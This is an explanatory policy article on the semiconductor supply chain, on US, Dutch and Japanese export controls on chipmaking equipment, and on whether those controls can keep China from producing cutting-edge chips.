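# Can US Control of the Chip Supply Chain Keep China from Making Cutting-Edge Chips?

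## How advanced chips are made and who controls each step

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. The most advanced chips hold billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing, and companies use them to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. China makes chips in large numbers but trails the leaders in making the most advanced ones. The machines needed to make those chips come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and the factories are mainly in Taiwan and South Korea. The United States uses export controls, rules that require sellers to get a licence before exporting certain goods, to keep the best of this equipment from Chinese chipmakers. It also presses its allies to do the same.

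Whether US control of the chip supply chain can stop China from making cutting-edge chips, or only delay it, depends heavily on how the chips are made and how many firms can supply each step. A step is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers that a buyer has no alternative when they refuse to sell. We can find the chokepoints by following one product, an AI processor from the American company Nvidia, from design to finished package.

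### Design

Nvidia designs its processors but owns no fabs (chip factories). It pays foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs, and its main foundry is TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company). Intel and Samsung design chips and also run their own fabs.

Engineers describe what a chip's circuits should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software helps them turn that description into a layout of billions of transistors. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book on the chip industry that Taiwan's diplomatic missions distribute, reports that three firms have about 70% of the EDA market: Cadence and Synopsys, which are American, and Mentor Graphics, a US-based subsidiary of Germany's Siemens. That figure comes from a 2022 article and may have changed since. In chip design, US companies had about 69% of the world market in 2024, Taiwanese companies 17% and Chinese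 companies 12%. Nvidia earned 57% of the combined revenue of the ten largest design firms in 2025.

China has a significant presence in chip design. HiSilicon, the design arm of the Chinese technology company Huawei, ranked eighth in the world in 2024 after its revenue doubled. But American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a 2025 paper from a think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, puts Chinese designers several years behind. Its main explanation is that they have no reason to design chips they cannot produce. If that is right, the design gap results largely from the manufacturing gap.

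### Building the circuit in layers

Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The leading wafer suppliers are Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco of Japan and GlobalWafers of Taiwan. The fab builds many copies of the circuit on each wafer and cuts them apart at the end. Each copy, before packaging, is called a die.

Chipmakers build the circuit in layers, repeating a series of steps for each one. The first step is deposition, in which a machine coats the whole wafer with a thin film of conducting or insulating material. The large suppliers of these machines are Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

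Next the fab patterns the film. A coater spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over it. A lithography machine then uses light to project a shrunken image of a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, onto the resist. The light changes the resist where it lands, so a developing liquid can wash away the unwanted part. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey 2024) compares the process to developing a photograph.

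Japanese companies dominate the chemical side of lithography. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm sell roughly three-quarters of the world's high-end photoresist, according to *Taiwan at the Core*, and nearly all of the kind that the most advanced machines need. Tokyo Electron had 91% of the market for coating and developing machines in 2025, according to the investment research firm Envalith. Almost all lithography machines come from ASML of the Netherlands and Canon and Nikon of Japan. They are so expensive that lithography accounted for nearly a quarter of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to industry figures in Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*

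The remaining resist shields part of the film, and an etching machine removes the unshielded part with a plasma or a liquid. Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron compete in the etching market, and Tokyo Electron has 23% of the plasma, or "dry", segment, according to Envalith. Other machines fire atoms of different elements into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which is how the transistors form. Between steps, the fab cleans the wafer, often on machines from SCREEN of Japan, and polishes it flat so that the next layer has an even surface.

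A fab also measures constantly, because an unnoticed defect in an early layer can ruin everything above it. American companies dominate this step more than any other in the fab. California's KLA held 73.8% of the market for measurement and inspection in 2025, and its nearest large rival, Applied Materials, held 9.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026). The Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, puts KLA's share at 60%. By either estimate, KLA sells more than all its competitors combined.

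The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times. The early rounds form the transistors, and the later ones add the copper wiring that connects them. At the end, the fab tests each die with fine probes, and the share of dies that work is called the yield.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, affects both what each chip costs and how many a factory can make. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies. At a yield of 90% the factory gets 54 working chips, and at 40% it gets 24. The wafer costs the same to process, so each working chip costs more than twice as much at the lower yield. American Compass cites expert guesses of 30 to 50% for Chinese AI chips and more than 90% for manufacturers in allied countries, but says reliable estimates are hard to find. The figure for allied countries cannot hold for every factory, since Samsung still has trouble with yield on its newest process.

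### Why the wavelength of the light matters

All the steps above are difficult, but lithography sets the limit on how small the parts of a circuit can be. A short formula gives that limit:

R = k1 × λ / NA

- R is the resolution: the narrowest line that a single exposure can print in a dense pattern of lines and equal gaps.
- λ (lambda) is the wavelength of the light. Shorter waves can draw finer lines.
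- NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. A wider cone carries finer detail.
- k1 is a number that covers everything else, such as the quality of the resist and the design of the mask. Engineers work to push it down, but for a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25.

The best machines that China can buy use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre. They are immersion machines: a film of water fills the gap between the last lens and the wafer. In air the numerical aperture can never exceed 1. Water bends light more strongly and lets it rise to 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28,

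R = 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm. With an NA of 0.33 and a k1 of 0.32,

R = 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm.

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter, but the lines it prints are only about three times finer because EUV optics collect a much narrower cone of light. Features shrink in both directions across the wafer, so about nine times as many fit into the same area.

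Immersion DUV has little room left to improve. Its k1 of 0.28 is already close to the floor of 0.25, and even there the resolution would be about 36 nm. To print anything finer, a fab without EUV has to build one pattern out of several coarser exposures or etching steps. This technique, called multipatterning, takes longer, costs more, and creates more chances for error.

EUV, by contrast, can still be improved to print finer features. ASML's newest "high-NA" machines raise the aperture to 0.55, which at the same k1 gives a resolution of about 8 nm. Nikkei Asia puts their price at $350 million each.

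Chinese fabs own many immersion DUV machines but no EUV machines. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's largest foundry, was due to receive its first EUV machine from ASML in 2019, but US pressure stopped the shipment.

### The one company that sells EUV machines, and its suppliers

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that sells EUV machines. It is also the largest maker of chipmaking equipment overall, with revenue of $27.5 billion in a market of $136.2 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. But its EUV monopoly relies on other companies. VerWey notes that ASML reportedly makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself and buys the rest from some 5,000 suppliers.

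In an EUV machine, a generator drops 50,000 beads of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, each bead 30 micrometres across. A powerful laser from the German company Trumpf vaporises each bead, and the hot tin gives off EUV light. Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, supplies the light source in which this happens.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps the light's whole path in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of the lenses used in older machines. Zeiss of Germany makes the mirrors, which are among the smoothest surfaces ever made. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optical system for the high-NA machine has around 65,000 parts and takes a year to build. The light reflects off the mask, which sits in a fast-moving holder from an ASML team in Connecticut, and then reaches the wafer. The wafer sits on a stage from VDL, a Dutch firm. The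 stage holds its position to less than a nanometre and corrects itself 20,000 times a second.

None of these suppliers is easy to replace. ASML bought nearly a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics subsidiary in 2016 to tie the two companies together, and they have worked on EUV optics for 25 years. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that the people who build the light source mostly have no idea how the optics work, because the two fields have little in common. Anyone trying to copy an EUV machine would have to solve several hard problems at once, each requiring its own body of experience, and then make the parts work together.

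The science behind EUV lithography also came from several countries. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented an early version in 1986 to a sceptical audience. In the same year, American reviewers turned down a similar proposal from AT&T Bell Laboratories. According to VerWey, US government laboratories then took up the idea, Intel invested $200 million in it in 1992, and a national programme with federal money followed in 1994. ASML turned this research into a product, but the first devices with EUV-made chips went on sale only in 2019. That timetable is discouraging for China, though China already knows the technology can work, which ASML and its partners had to find out.

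### Nodes, and where the manufacturers stand

Chipmakers give their manufacturing processes names such as 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. Each name marks a node, a generation of the technology that fits more transistors into the same space or uses less power than the one before. The names once matched a real dimension on the chip, but they are now just labels. The calculation above shows that a standard EUV machine cannot print a line anywhere near 2 nm wide. The labels also don't match exactly from one company to another.

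The newest node in production is 2 nm. Intel's 2 nm PC processor and Samsung's 2 nm phone processor reached the market first, in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC followed, earning its first 2 nm revenue in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

Being first has not helped Samsung's foundry business much. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts TSMC at 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung at 6% and SMIC at 5%, and says Samsung still has to improve its 2 nm yield to win orders. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) forecasts a 44% share for TSMC for the year, but it counts a wider market that includes companies making chips for themselves.

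AI processors do not always use the newest node. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips on a 4 nm process, and Nvidia has reserved large amounts of 4 nm and 3 nm capacity. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore, in principle, make a capable AI chip without reaching 2 nm.

SMIC's most advanced established process is 7 nm, three named generations behind 2 nm. In 2025 Nikkei Asia found that SMIC's engineers were working around the clock to expand production at 14 nm and 7 nm. It also found that they still relied on foreign tools acquired before the controls to make the more advanced chips.

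SMIC's 5% share of world revenue is a poor measure of this gap because it combines old and new nodes. SMIC's sales rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, to more than $3 billion, which TrendForce attributes to demand for PC and notebook chips, demand for the chips that support AI processors, and a memory shortage. TSMC sold $40.2 billion in the same quarter. American Compass cites a 2024 estimate that TSMC makes 80 to 90% of the world's chips at nodes below 7 nm. In 2025, TSMC spent $40.9 billion on plant and equipment, while SMIC spent $7.3 billion.

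### Memory and packaging

A finished processor die still needs memory. AI models need to move large amounts of data in and out of the processor, faster than ordinary memory chips elsewhere on the circuit board can deliver it, so AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of several memory dies stacked together, joined by vertical connections and placed right beside the processor.

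Three companies sell nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung's share was only 15% a year earlier, so the ranking may still change.

No Chinese company appears in that list, but ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is growing fast in DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and the type of chip stacked to make HBM. CXMT's share of the world DRAM market rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026. Its share slipped to 9% in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), and the analysts behind that figure think it could fall further as the Korean firms begin to supply HBM4, the newest generation of HBM.

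In the last stage, packaging, a factory cuts the wafer into dies, mounts the good ones in protective housings and tests the result. This is difficult for an AI processor because the processor and its memory stacks must sit side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), has been in short supply since 2023. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month, but *Taiwan at the Core* cites a TrendForce forecast that the shortage will only begin to ease in 2027.

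Ordinary packaging is much more open, and China is strong in it. Chinese firms earned 28.5% of the combined revenue of the ten largest packaging contractors in 2024, up from 25.9% the year before, while ASE of Taiwan led with 44.6%. These figures leave out the packaging TSMC does in its own plants, so they are a poor guide to who can package an AI processor.

### Who holds what

The table shows the main steps, with companies grouped by the country where they are headquartered. The market shares are best read as orders of magnitude because they come from different years and use different market definitions. An empty cell means the country has no leading supplier on this list, though it may well have smaller ones.

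| Step | United States | Netherlands | Japan | Taiwan | South Korea | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Mentor: about 70% | | | | | Siemens (owns Mentor) | |
| Chip design, 2024 | 69% | | | 17% | | | 12% |
| Silicon wafers | | | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | GlobalWafers | | | |
| High-end photoresist | | | about 75% | | | | |
| Coating and developing machines, 2025 | | | Tokyo Electron: 91% | | | | |
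| EUV lithography | Cymer (light source) | ASML: 100% | | | | Zeiss (mirrors), Trumpf (laser) | |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research | | Tokyo Electron (23% of dry etching) | | | | |
| Cleaning | | | SCREEN | | | | |
| Measurement and inspection | KLA: 60–74% | | | | | | |
| All chipmaking machines, ten largest suppliers, Q3 2025 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | | | | 4.4% |
| Foundry, Q3 2026 | GlobalFoundries: 3% | | | TSMC: 75%; UMC: 4% | Samsung: 6% | | SMIC: 5% |
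| HBM, Q2 2026 | Micron: 18% | | | | SK Hynix: 50%; Samsung: 33% | | |
| Packaging, ten largest contractors, 2024 | 15% | | | 54% | 2% | | 28.5% |

China buys more chipmaking machines than any other country, accounting for $11 billion, or about 30%, of the industry's $36.6 billion in billings in the first quarter of 2026. Its own toolmakers had only 6.5% of the market for machines that process wafers in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026), up from 1.2% in 2021. Export controls have force because China buys far more of these machines than it can make.

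The United States has the largest share of the supply chain, but not all of it. American companies and sites accounted for 38% of the industry's value added in 2022, compared with 12% each for Japan and South Korea and 11% each for Taiwan, China and the European Union, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate reproduced in *Taiwan at the Core*.

What Washington could achieve by acting alone therefore varies by step. A Chinese fab would struggle to find a full replacement abroad if KLA stopped selling its inspection machines, but it could turn to Tokyo Electron if Lam Research stopped selling etching machines. American suppliers have little photoresist to withhold, and if Micron stopped selling HBM, the two larger producers could still sell it.

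EUV lithography is the strongest chokepoint and also the one over which control is most widely shared. The Netherlands assembles the machines but needs mirrors and lasers from Germany and a light source from the United States, and the machines are of little use without Japanese photoresist. The United States can keep them out of China only if the Dutch government agrees, or if US law applies to them because they contain American technology.

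## How the United States controls exports from other countries

American export law covers many goods that never pass through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to exporters anywhere whose goods are "subject to" them. Since 2020 the bureau has widened that category several times to cover foreign goods bound for China's chip industry. It has also exempted close allies from some of the most important rules, which is why the Dutch government still makes the main decisions about exporting lithography machines.

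### The legal tools

The simplest tool is a licence requirement for goods that leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, and exporters check their product and its destination against it. Chipmaking machines fall mainly into two tiers. The upper tier holds machines designed for advanced chips, including EUV scanners, which need a licence for any customer in China. The lower tier holds machines that advanced fabs need but older fabs also use. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which created the lower tier, requires a licence for these machines only if the customer makes advanced chips or is on a special blacklist.

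A related requirement depends on the factory and not on the product. A seller needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations, however ordinary, if it knows that a Chinese fab will use the item to make chips at a site that produces "advanced-node" chips. Three kinds of chip count as advanced:

- logic chips (processors and the like) made at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with transistors that are not flat
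- NAND flash, the memory used for storage, with 128 or more layers
- DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

The bureau treats each building as a separate site, so a company can run an unrestricted fab next to a restricted one. If the two are connected so that wafers can pass between them, the seller must treat both as advanced unless it can show otherwise. Under a similar rule, anyone who supplies Chinese toolmakers with a listed item for developing or building chipmaking machines needs a licence.

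These requirements would be easy to avoid if they applied only to goods shipped from the United States, so the regulations also cover some foreign products with US content. A foreign product bound for China normally becomes subject to the regulations if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, a limit known as the *de minimis* threshold. The bureau has cut this threshold to zero for some chipmaking machines, so a single American chip can be enough to make a machine subject to the regulations.

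The foreign direct product rule goes further because it can cover a machine with no American parts. It can apply to a foreign-made machine that is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. Since December 2024, it can also apply to a machine that contains a part, such as a chip, from a plant of that kind. American tools are so common in chip factories that the bureau tells exporters to presume that any chip was made with at least one of them. Nearly every modern chipmaking machine contains chips, so the rule could cover almost all of them.

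The bureau limits this reach by applying the rule only to particular combinations of goods, destinations and customers. One version covers upper-tier machines going to China, and another covers a wider range of machines going to certain named companies. Both largely exempt exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany but not South Korea or Taiwan.

The named companies come from the Entity List, a US list of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and the flash-memory maker YMTC since 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. A listing has no effect on goods that are not subject to the regulations, so for some companies the Bureau of Industry and Security adds a footnote that applies a version of the foreign direct product rule to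 them. It reserves "footnote 5" for companies that it believes are making advanced-node chips or may start to.

The last tool restricts "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They need a licence to help ship an upper-tier machine to China, even if the machine is entirely foreign, or to support chip production at an advanced Chinese fab. Since October 2023 the bureau has exempted individual Americans who work for companies from allied countries, so ASML's American engineers can do work that would be illegal for an American toolmaker.

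### One Dutch scanner on its way to Shanghai

Suppose ASML wants to ship an NXT:1980i, an older immersion DUV scanner, from its Dutch plant to a Shanghai fab where SMIC makes 7 nm chips. Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* says the machine is suitable for making 7 nm chips and possibly, with multipatterning, finer ones.

The ordinary licence requirement does not apply, because the scanner is not shipped from the United States. The US-content test probably does not apply either. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at zero for this class of scanner when it is bound for a fab that makes advanced logic chips. But under the bureau's published regulations, the zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list, which the Netherlands did in September 2024. The scanner probably does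 not exceed the normal 25% threshold, since the bureau would hardly have needed a zero threshold if it did.

The scanner fits the description in the foreign direct product rule because it contains chips, but a Dutch company shipping it from the Netherlands falls under the exemption for the 33 countries. SMIC's place on the Entity List doesn't change this, because the footnote that extends the rule to named companies has the same exemption. The ban on support by US persons also doesn't apply to ASML's Dutch staff.

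The only remaining control is the Dutch export licence. ASML cannot ship the scanner without it, but no US rule prevents the sale if the Dutch government grants it.

Small changes to the route would make US law apply again. If SMIC's fab has a footnote 5 entry, ASML would need a US licence to send the fab the same scanner from a warehouse in Singapore, or to move it there from another customer in China. A South Korean company exporting such a machine from its own country to a footnote 5 fab would need a US licence unless South Korea had an equivalent control.

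The United States therefore depends on the Dutch government largely by its own choice. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it exempts the countries on the list because their governments belong to international export control agreements and have their own legal power to control the machines. The bureau could remove the Netherlands from the list by amending the regulations. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would push the bureau to act against allies that do not match American controls.

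### How the controls grew, 2018 to 2025

Washington had no such rules for lithography machines when it first tried to keep one out of China, so it relied on diplomacy. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the export of an EUV machine that SMIC was due to receive in 2019. Under heavy US pressure, it blocked the delivery at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That block remains in place, but Chinese fabs turned to immersion DUV machines, which no government was restricting at the time.

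The Huawei case showed that the United States could block a foreign chipmaker's sales without the consent of the chipmaker's government. When the bureau added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, Huawei lost access to American goods but not to the chips that TSMC made for it in Taiwan. In May 2020 the bureau extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs with American equipment, and in August it widened the rule to cover almost any chip bound for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In December the bureau added SMIC, the obvious replacement for TSMC, to the Entity List.

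In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had mostly targeted individual companies, began to target a whole level of technology. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* required licences for advanced AI chips and for the American tools that make them, and it restricted support by US persons. It also added foreign direct product rules for AI chips and supercomputers, but not for chipmaking machines. American toolmakers lost business at advanced Chinese fabs that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still serve.

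Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Dutch rule took effect in September and covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, along with some deposition equipment. Both rules require a licence for the listed machines, so each government can refuse a Chinese buyer while approving others, though neither rule names China. ASML said in January 2024 that it did not expect to receive licences to ship the NXT:2000i or later models to China.

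The Dutch list left out the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which a fab can also use to make 7 nm chips. In October 2023 the United States controlled them through the zero threshold described above. The new rules took effect on 17 November, according to Covington's *US Expands October 7 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). For almost a year, ASML needed American permission to ship these Dutch-built machines to certain Chinese customers. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for both models. China's commerce ministry protested that the United States was coercing other countries, although the change mostly moved licensing decisions from the US government to the Dutch government.

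The largest package came in December 2024. It added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and put 140 organisations on the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Sixteen entries, nine of them new, received footnote 5. The bureau also wrote the two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking machines because it found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines that relied on US technology. Given the exemptions, these rules mainly stop toolmakers from moving production or shipments to countries with weaker controls.

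Allied producers received no such exemption for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The same package requires a US licence to send separate HBM stacks to China, including stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea with American technology. The test is the speed of a stack divided by its area:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second / square millimetres

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that covers 100 square millimetres and moves 800 gigabytes a second has a density of 8, four times the limit. Every HBM stack in production when the rule was issued exceeded it. The bureau presumes that it will deny applications to supply Chinese companies, though HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the separate rules for AI chips. The bureau said it aimed to slow China's efforts to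 make advanced AI chips at home, a more modest goal than stopping them.

The package also dealt with software that customers already have. Design programs and some machines need a digital key that the customer must renew periodically. The bureau clarified that if a supplier would now need a licence to supply the product itself, it also needs one to issue a new key. A Chinese company that bought its software legally can therefore lose the use of it when the key expires.

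The Entity List restricts only the companies it names, so a supplier can sell to a listed company's separate subsidiary unless another rule forbids it. In September 2025 the bureau tried to close this gap with the "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50% or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which together reach the threshold. Control without ownership, such as through board seats, would not count.

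The rule was in force for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Shortly before the one-year suspension ended, the bureau extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule will apply again after that date unless the bureau acts.

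### What is in force and what China can still buy

As of December 2026, the United States has made no substantive change to its December 2024 controls on chipmaking machines, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. A November 2026 rule on remote computing covers AI chips rather than these machines. The 2024 package includes a temporary licence that lets American and allied companies have certain parts for chipmaking machines produced in China. Under the 2024 text, that licence expires on 31 December 2026.

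The table shows how the rules treat the main kinds of equipment. "Advanced" means a fab that makes chips above the thresholds listed earlier.

| Equipment | Advanced Chinese fabs | Other Chinese fabs |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Not sold | Not sold |
| Newer immersion DUV scanners (ASML NXT:2000i and later) | Dutch licence, which ASML does not expect to get | Dutch licence, which ASML does not expect to get |
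| Older immersion DUV scanners (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| Dry DUV scanners, which print coarser patterns | No Dutch licence under these rules | No Dutch licence under these rules |
| American machines designed for advanced chips | US licence, normally refused | US licence, case by case |
| American machines that older fabs also use | US licence | No licence, unless the fab is on the Entity List |

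The NXT:1970i and 1980i are therefore the best lithography machines that ASML can realistically still sell to China. The Dutch government prefers to decide on export applications case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so the rules alone are not enough to predict which ones it will approve. A fab that makes 28 nm chips for cars has a stronger case for approval than one that makes 7 nm AI processors, but a scanner sold to the car-chip fab could also help make 7 nm processors if it ends up in a fab that produces them.

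American suppliers may need a US licence to sell to a company on the Entity List, even for a fab that makes only older chips. The 2024 package created an exception for such fabs, though only one organisation qualified at first. Under the exception, the supplier has to notify the bureau 45 days before each shipment and confirm every year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced chips. Tom's Hardware does not count CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, among the listed firms, but the end-use rule still applies wherever its DRAM passes the threshold.

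These rules still allow a large trade with China. Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* reports that China accounted for 23% of ASML's €8.4 billion in system sales in the third quarter of 2026, or about €1.9 billion. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together took in $19 billion from China in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports.

The Netherlands and Japan mainly restrict exports of listed types of machine, so their companies can usually sell unlisted machines even to an advanced fab. The United States also restricts exports based on the customer and the intended use, so an American company needs a licence to sell the same fab even a simple pump or valve.

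The difference matters most for servicing, which includes the repairs, spare parts, software updates and engineering support that installed machines need. US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies service equipment there, according to ChinaTalk, even types of machines they can no longer sell there. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. ASML can still repair the NXT:2000i machines that SMIC owns, for example, though SMIC cannot expect to buy more.

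## Three answers to the question

Whether these controls can keep China from making cutting-edge chips depends partly on what counts as making them. The phrase can refer to at least four achievements:

- One working chip: a fab or laboratory produces a chip at a given node that does its job, whatever it cost.
- Commercial volume: a fab makes such chips in the numbers that customers want, at a yield they can afford.
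- An all-Chinese tool chain: a fab does this with machines from Chinese suppliers only.
- Parity: Chinese fabs match the best that TSMC, Samsung and Intel are producing at the time, a standard that rises every few years.

China need not reach these in order. TSMC leads the world using machines from abroad, so China would not have to make all its own machines to match it. China could also equip a 28 nm fab entirely from Chinese suppliers before it can make 5 nm chips in volume on foreign machines.

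SMIC has had a working 7 nm line since July 2021, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Producing chips in volume has been harder. Allen's industry sources put SMIC's yield on large AI dies at about 20% in early 2025, though the Financial Times reported 40%.

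In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that a fab with only Chinese machines could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips, which reached the market in 2004. McGuire worked on export controls in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. McGuire also estimated that China's best logic process was three generations behind the leaders, up from two in 2019, and that the gap was five generations at the node where Chinese fabs have enough capacity.

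People can accept all of these figures and still disagree about whether the controls work. When Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor in August 2023, many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed, because China had made a chip that Washington had tried to stop it from making. McGuire notes that China still could not make anything better than 7 nm at scale in late 2025, and concludes that the controls have held Chinese chipmaking back more than anything else has.

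US officials have used two standards of success. The regulations set a fixed line at 16 or 14 nm for logic chips, and McGuire says the Biden administration aimed to stop China from making anything that advanced. SMIC has already passed that line by making 7 nm chips. But in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. By that standard, a widening gap counts as success despite SMIC's progress.

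The right standard also depends on what one is worried about. *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that chips a decade or so behind the leaders are good enough for modern weapons. If so, a lead in cutting-edge chips does little to limit China's conventional arms. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a 2025 commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), describes China's goal as products good enough to replace imports, which requires making chips in volume but not matching the best ones. If the main worry is AI, both the number of chips and the power of each one matter, since total computing power is roughly the product of the two.

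People also confuse the standards when they quote forecasts. ASML's chief executive said in late 2024 that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, and McGuire cites the remark as the time China needs to build machines as good as ASML's best. A country that stays 15 years behind would match today's machines in 15 years, but ASML would have better ones by then, so neither version means that China catches up in that time. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had developed a prototype EUV machine, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*. A prototype is a step towards a Chinese tool chain, but a factory cannot yet rely on it.

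### The controls can hold for a decade or more

McGuire makes the fullest case for this answer, starting with the machines, which account for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab. Five companies sell 80 to 85% of the world's chipmaking machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. A country that cannot buy from these companies has to learn to build most of what they sell.

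McGuire accepts that China is extremely good at copying foreign technology and producing it cheaply, as it did with solar panels and batteries, but thinks chipmaking tools are a much harder problem. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he called making them the "single hardest thing on earth" for China to do for itself. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts. Other tools also work close to the limits of physics. An etching machine has to stop at the right layer of atoms across billions of features, and some deposition machines build a film one atomic layer at a time.

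The number of tools matters as well as their difficulty. A fab needs good machines for lithography, etching, deposition, ion implantation, measurement and cleaning, and one missing type can hold up the whole line. Suppose China had an 80% chance of mastering each of these six by some date, and that success with one had no bearing on the others. The chance of mastering all six would be

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

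or about one in four. Real tools are not independent in this way, because a government that pays for one can pay for all of them, and a fab can sometimes accept a poor tool and a lower yield. Still, the sum explains why McGuire is not much moved by news of a breakthrough in one machine.

The leading companies also keep advancing. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, points out that Chinese makers of solar panels and electric cars faced Western rivals that had barely invested in those products, while SMIC and Huawei compete with some of the best-funded companies in the world. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei and found that Nvidia's best chip, about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. McGuire's earlier comparisons put the 2027 figure at about 25. The ratio depends on which chips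 are compared, but the gap grows in every comparison.

McGuire does not think today's rules are enough. In *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect China's several hundred DUV machines to print millions of high-end dies in 2026. The claim is therefore that the controls can hold if Washington and its allies close the gaps.

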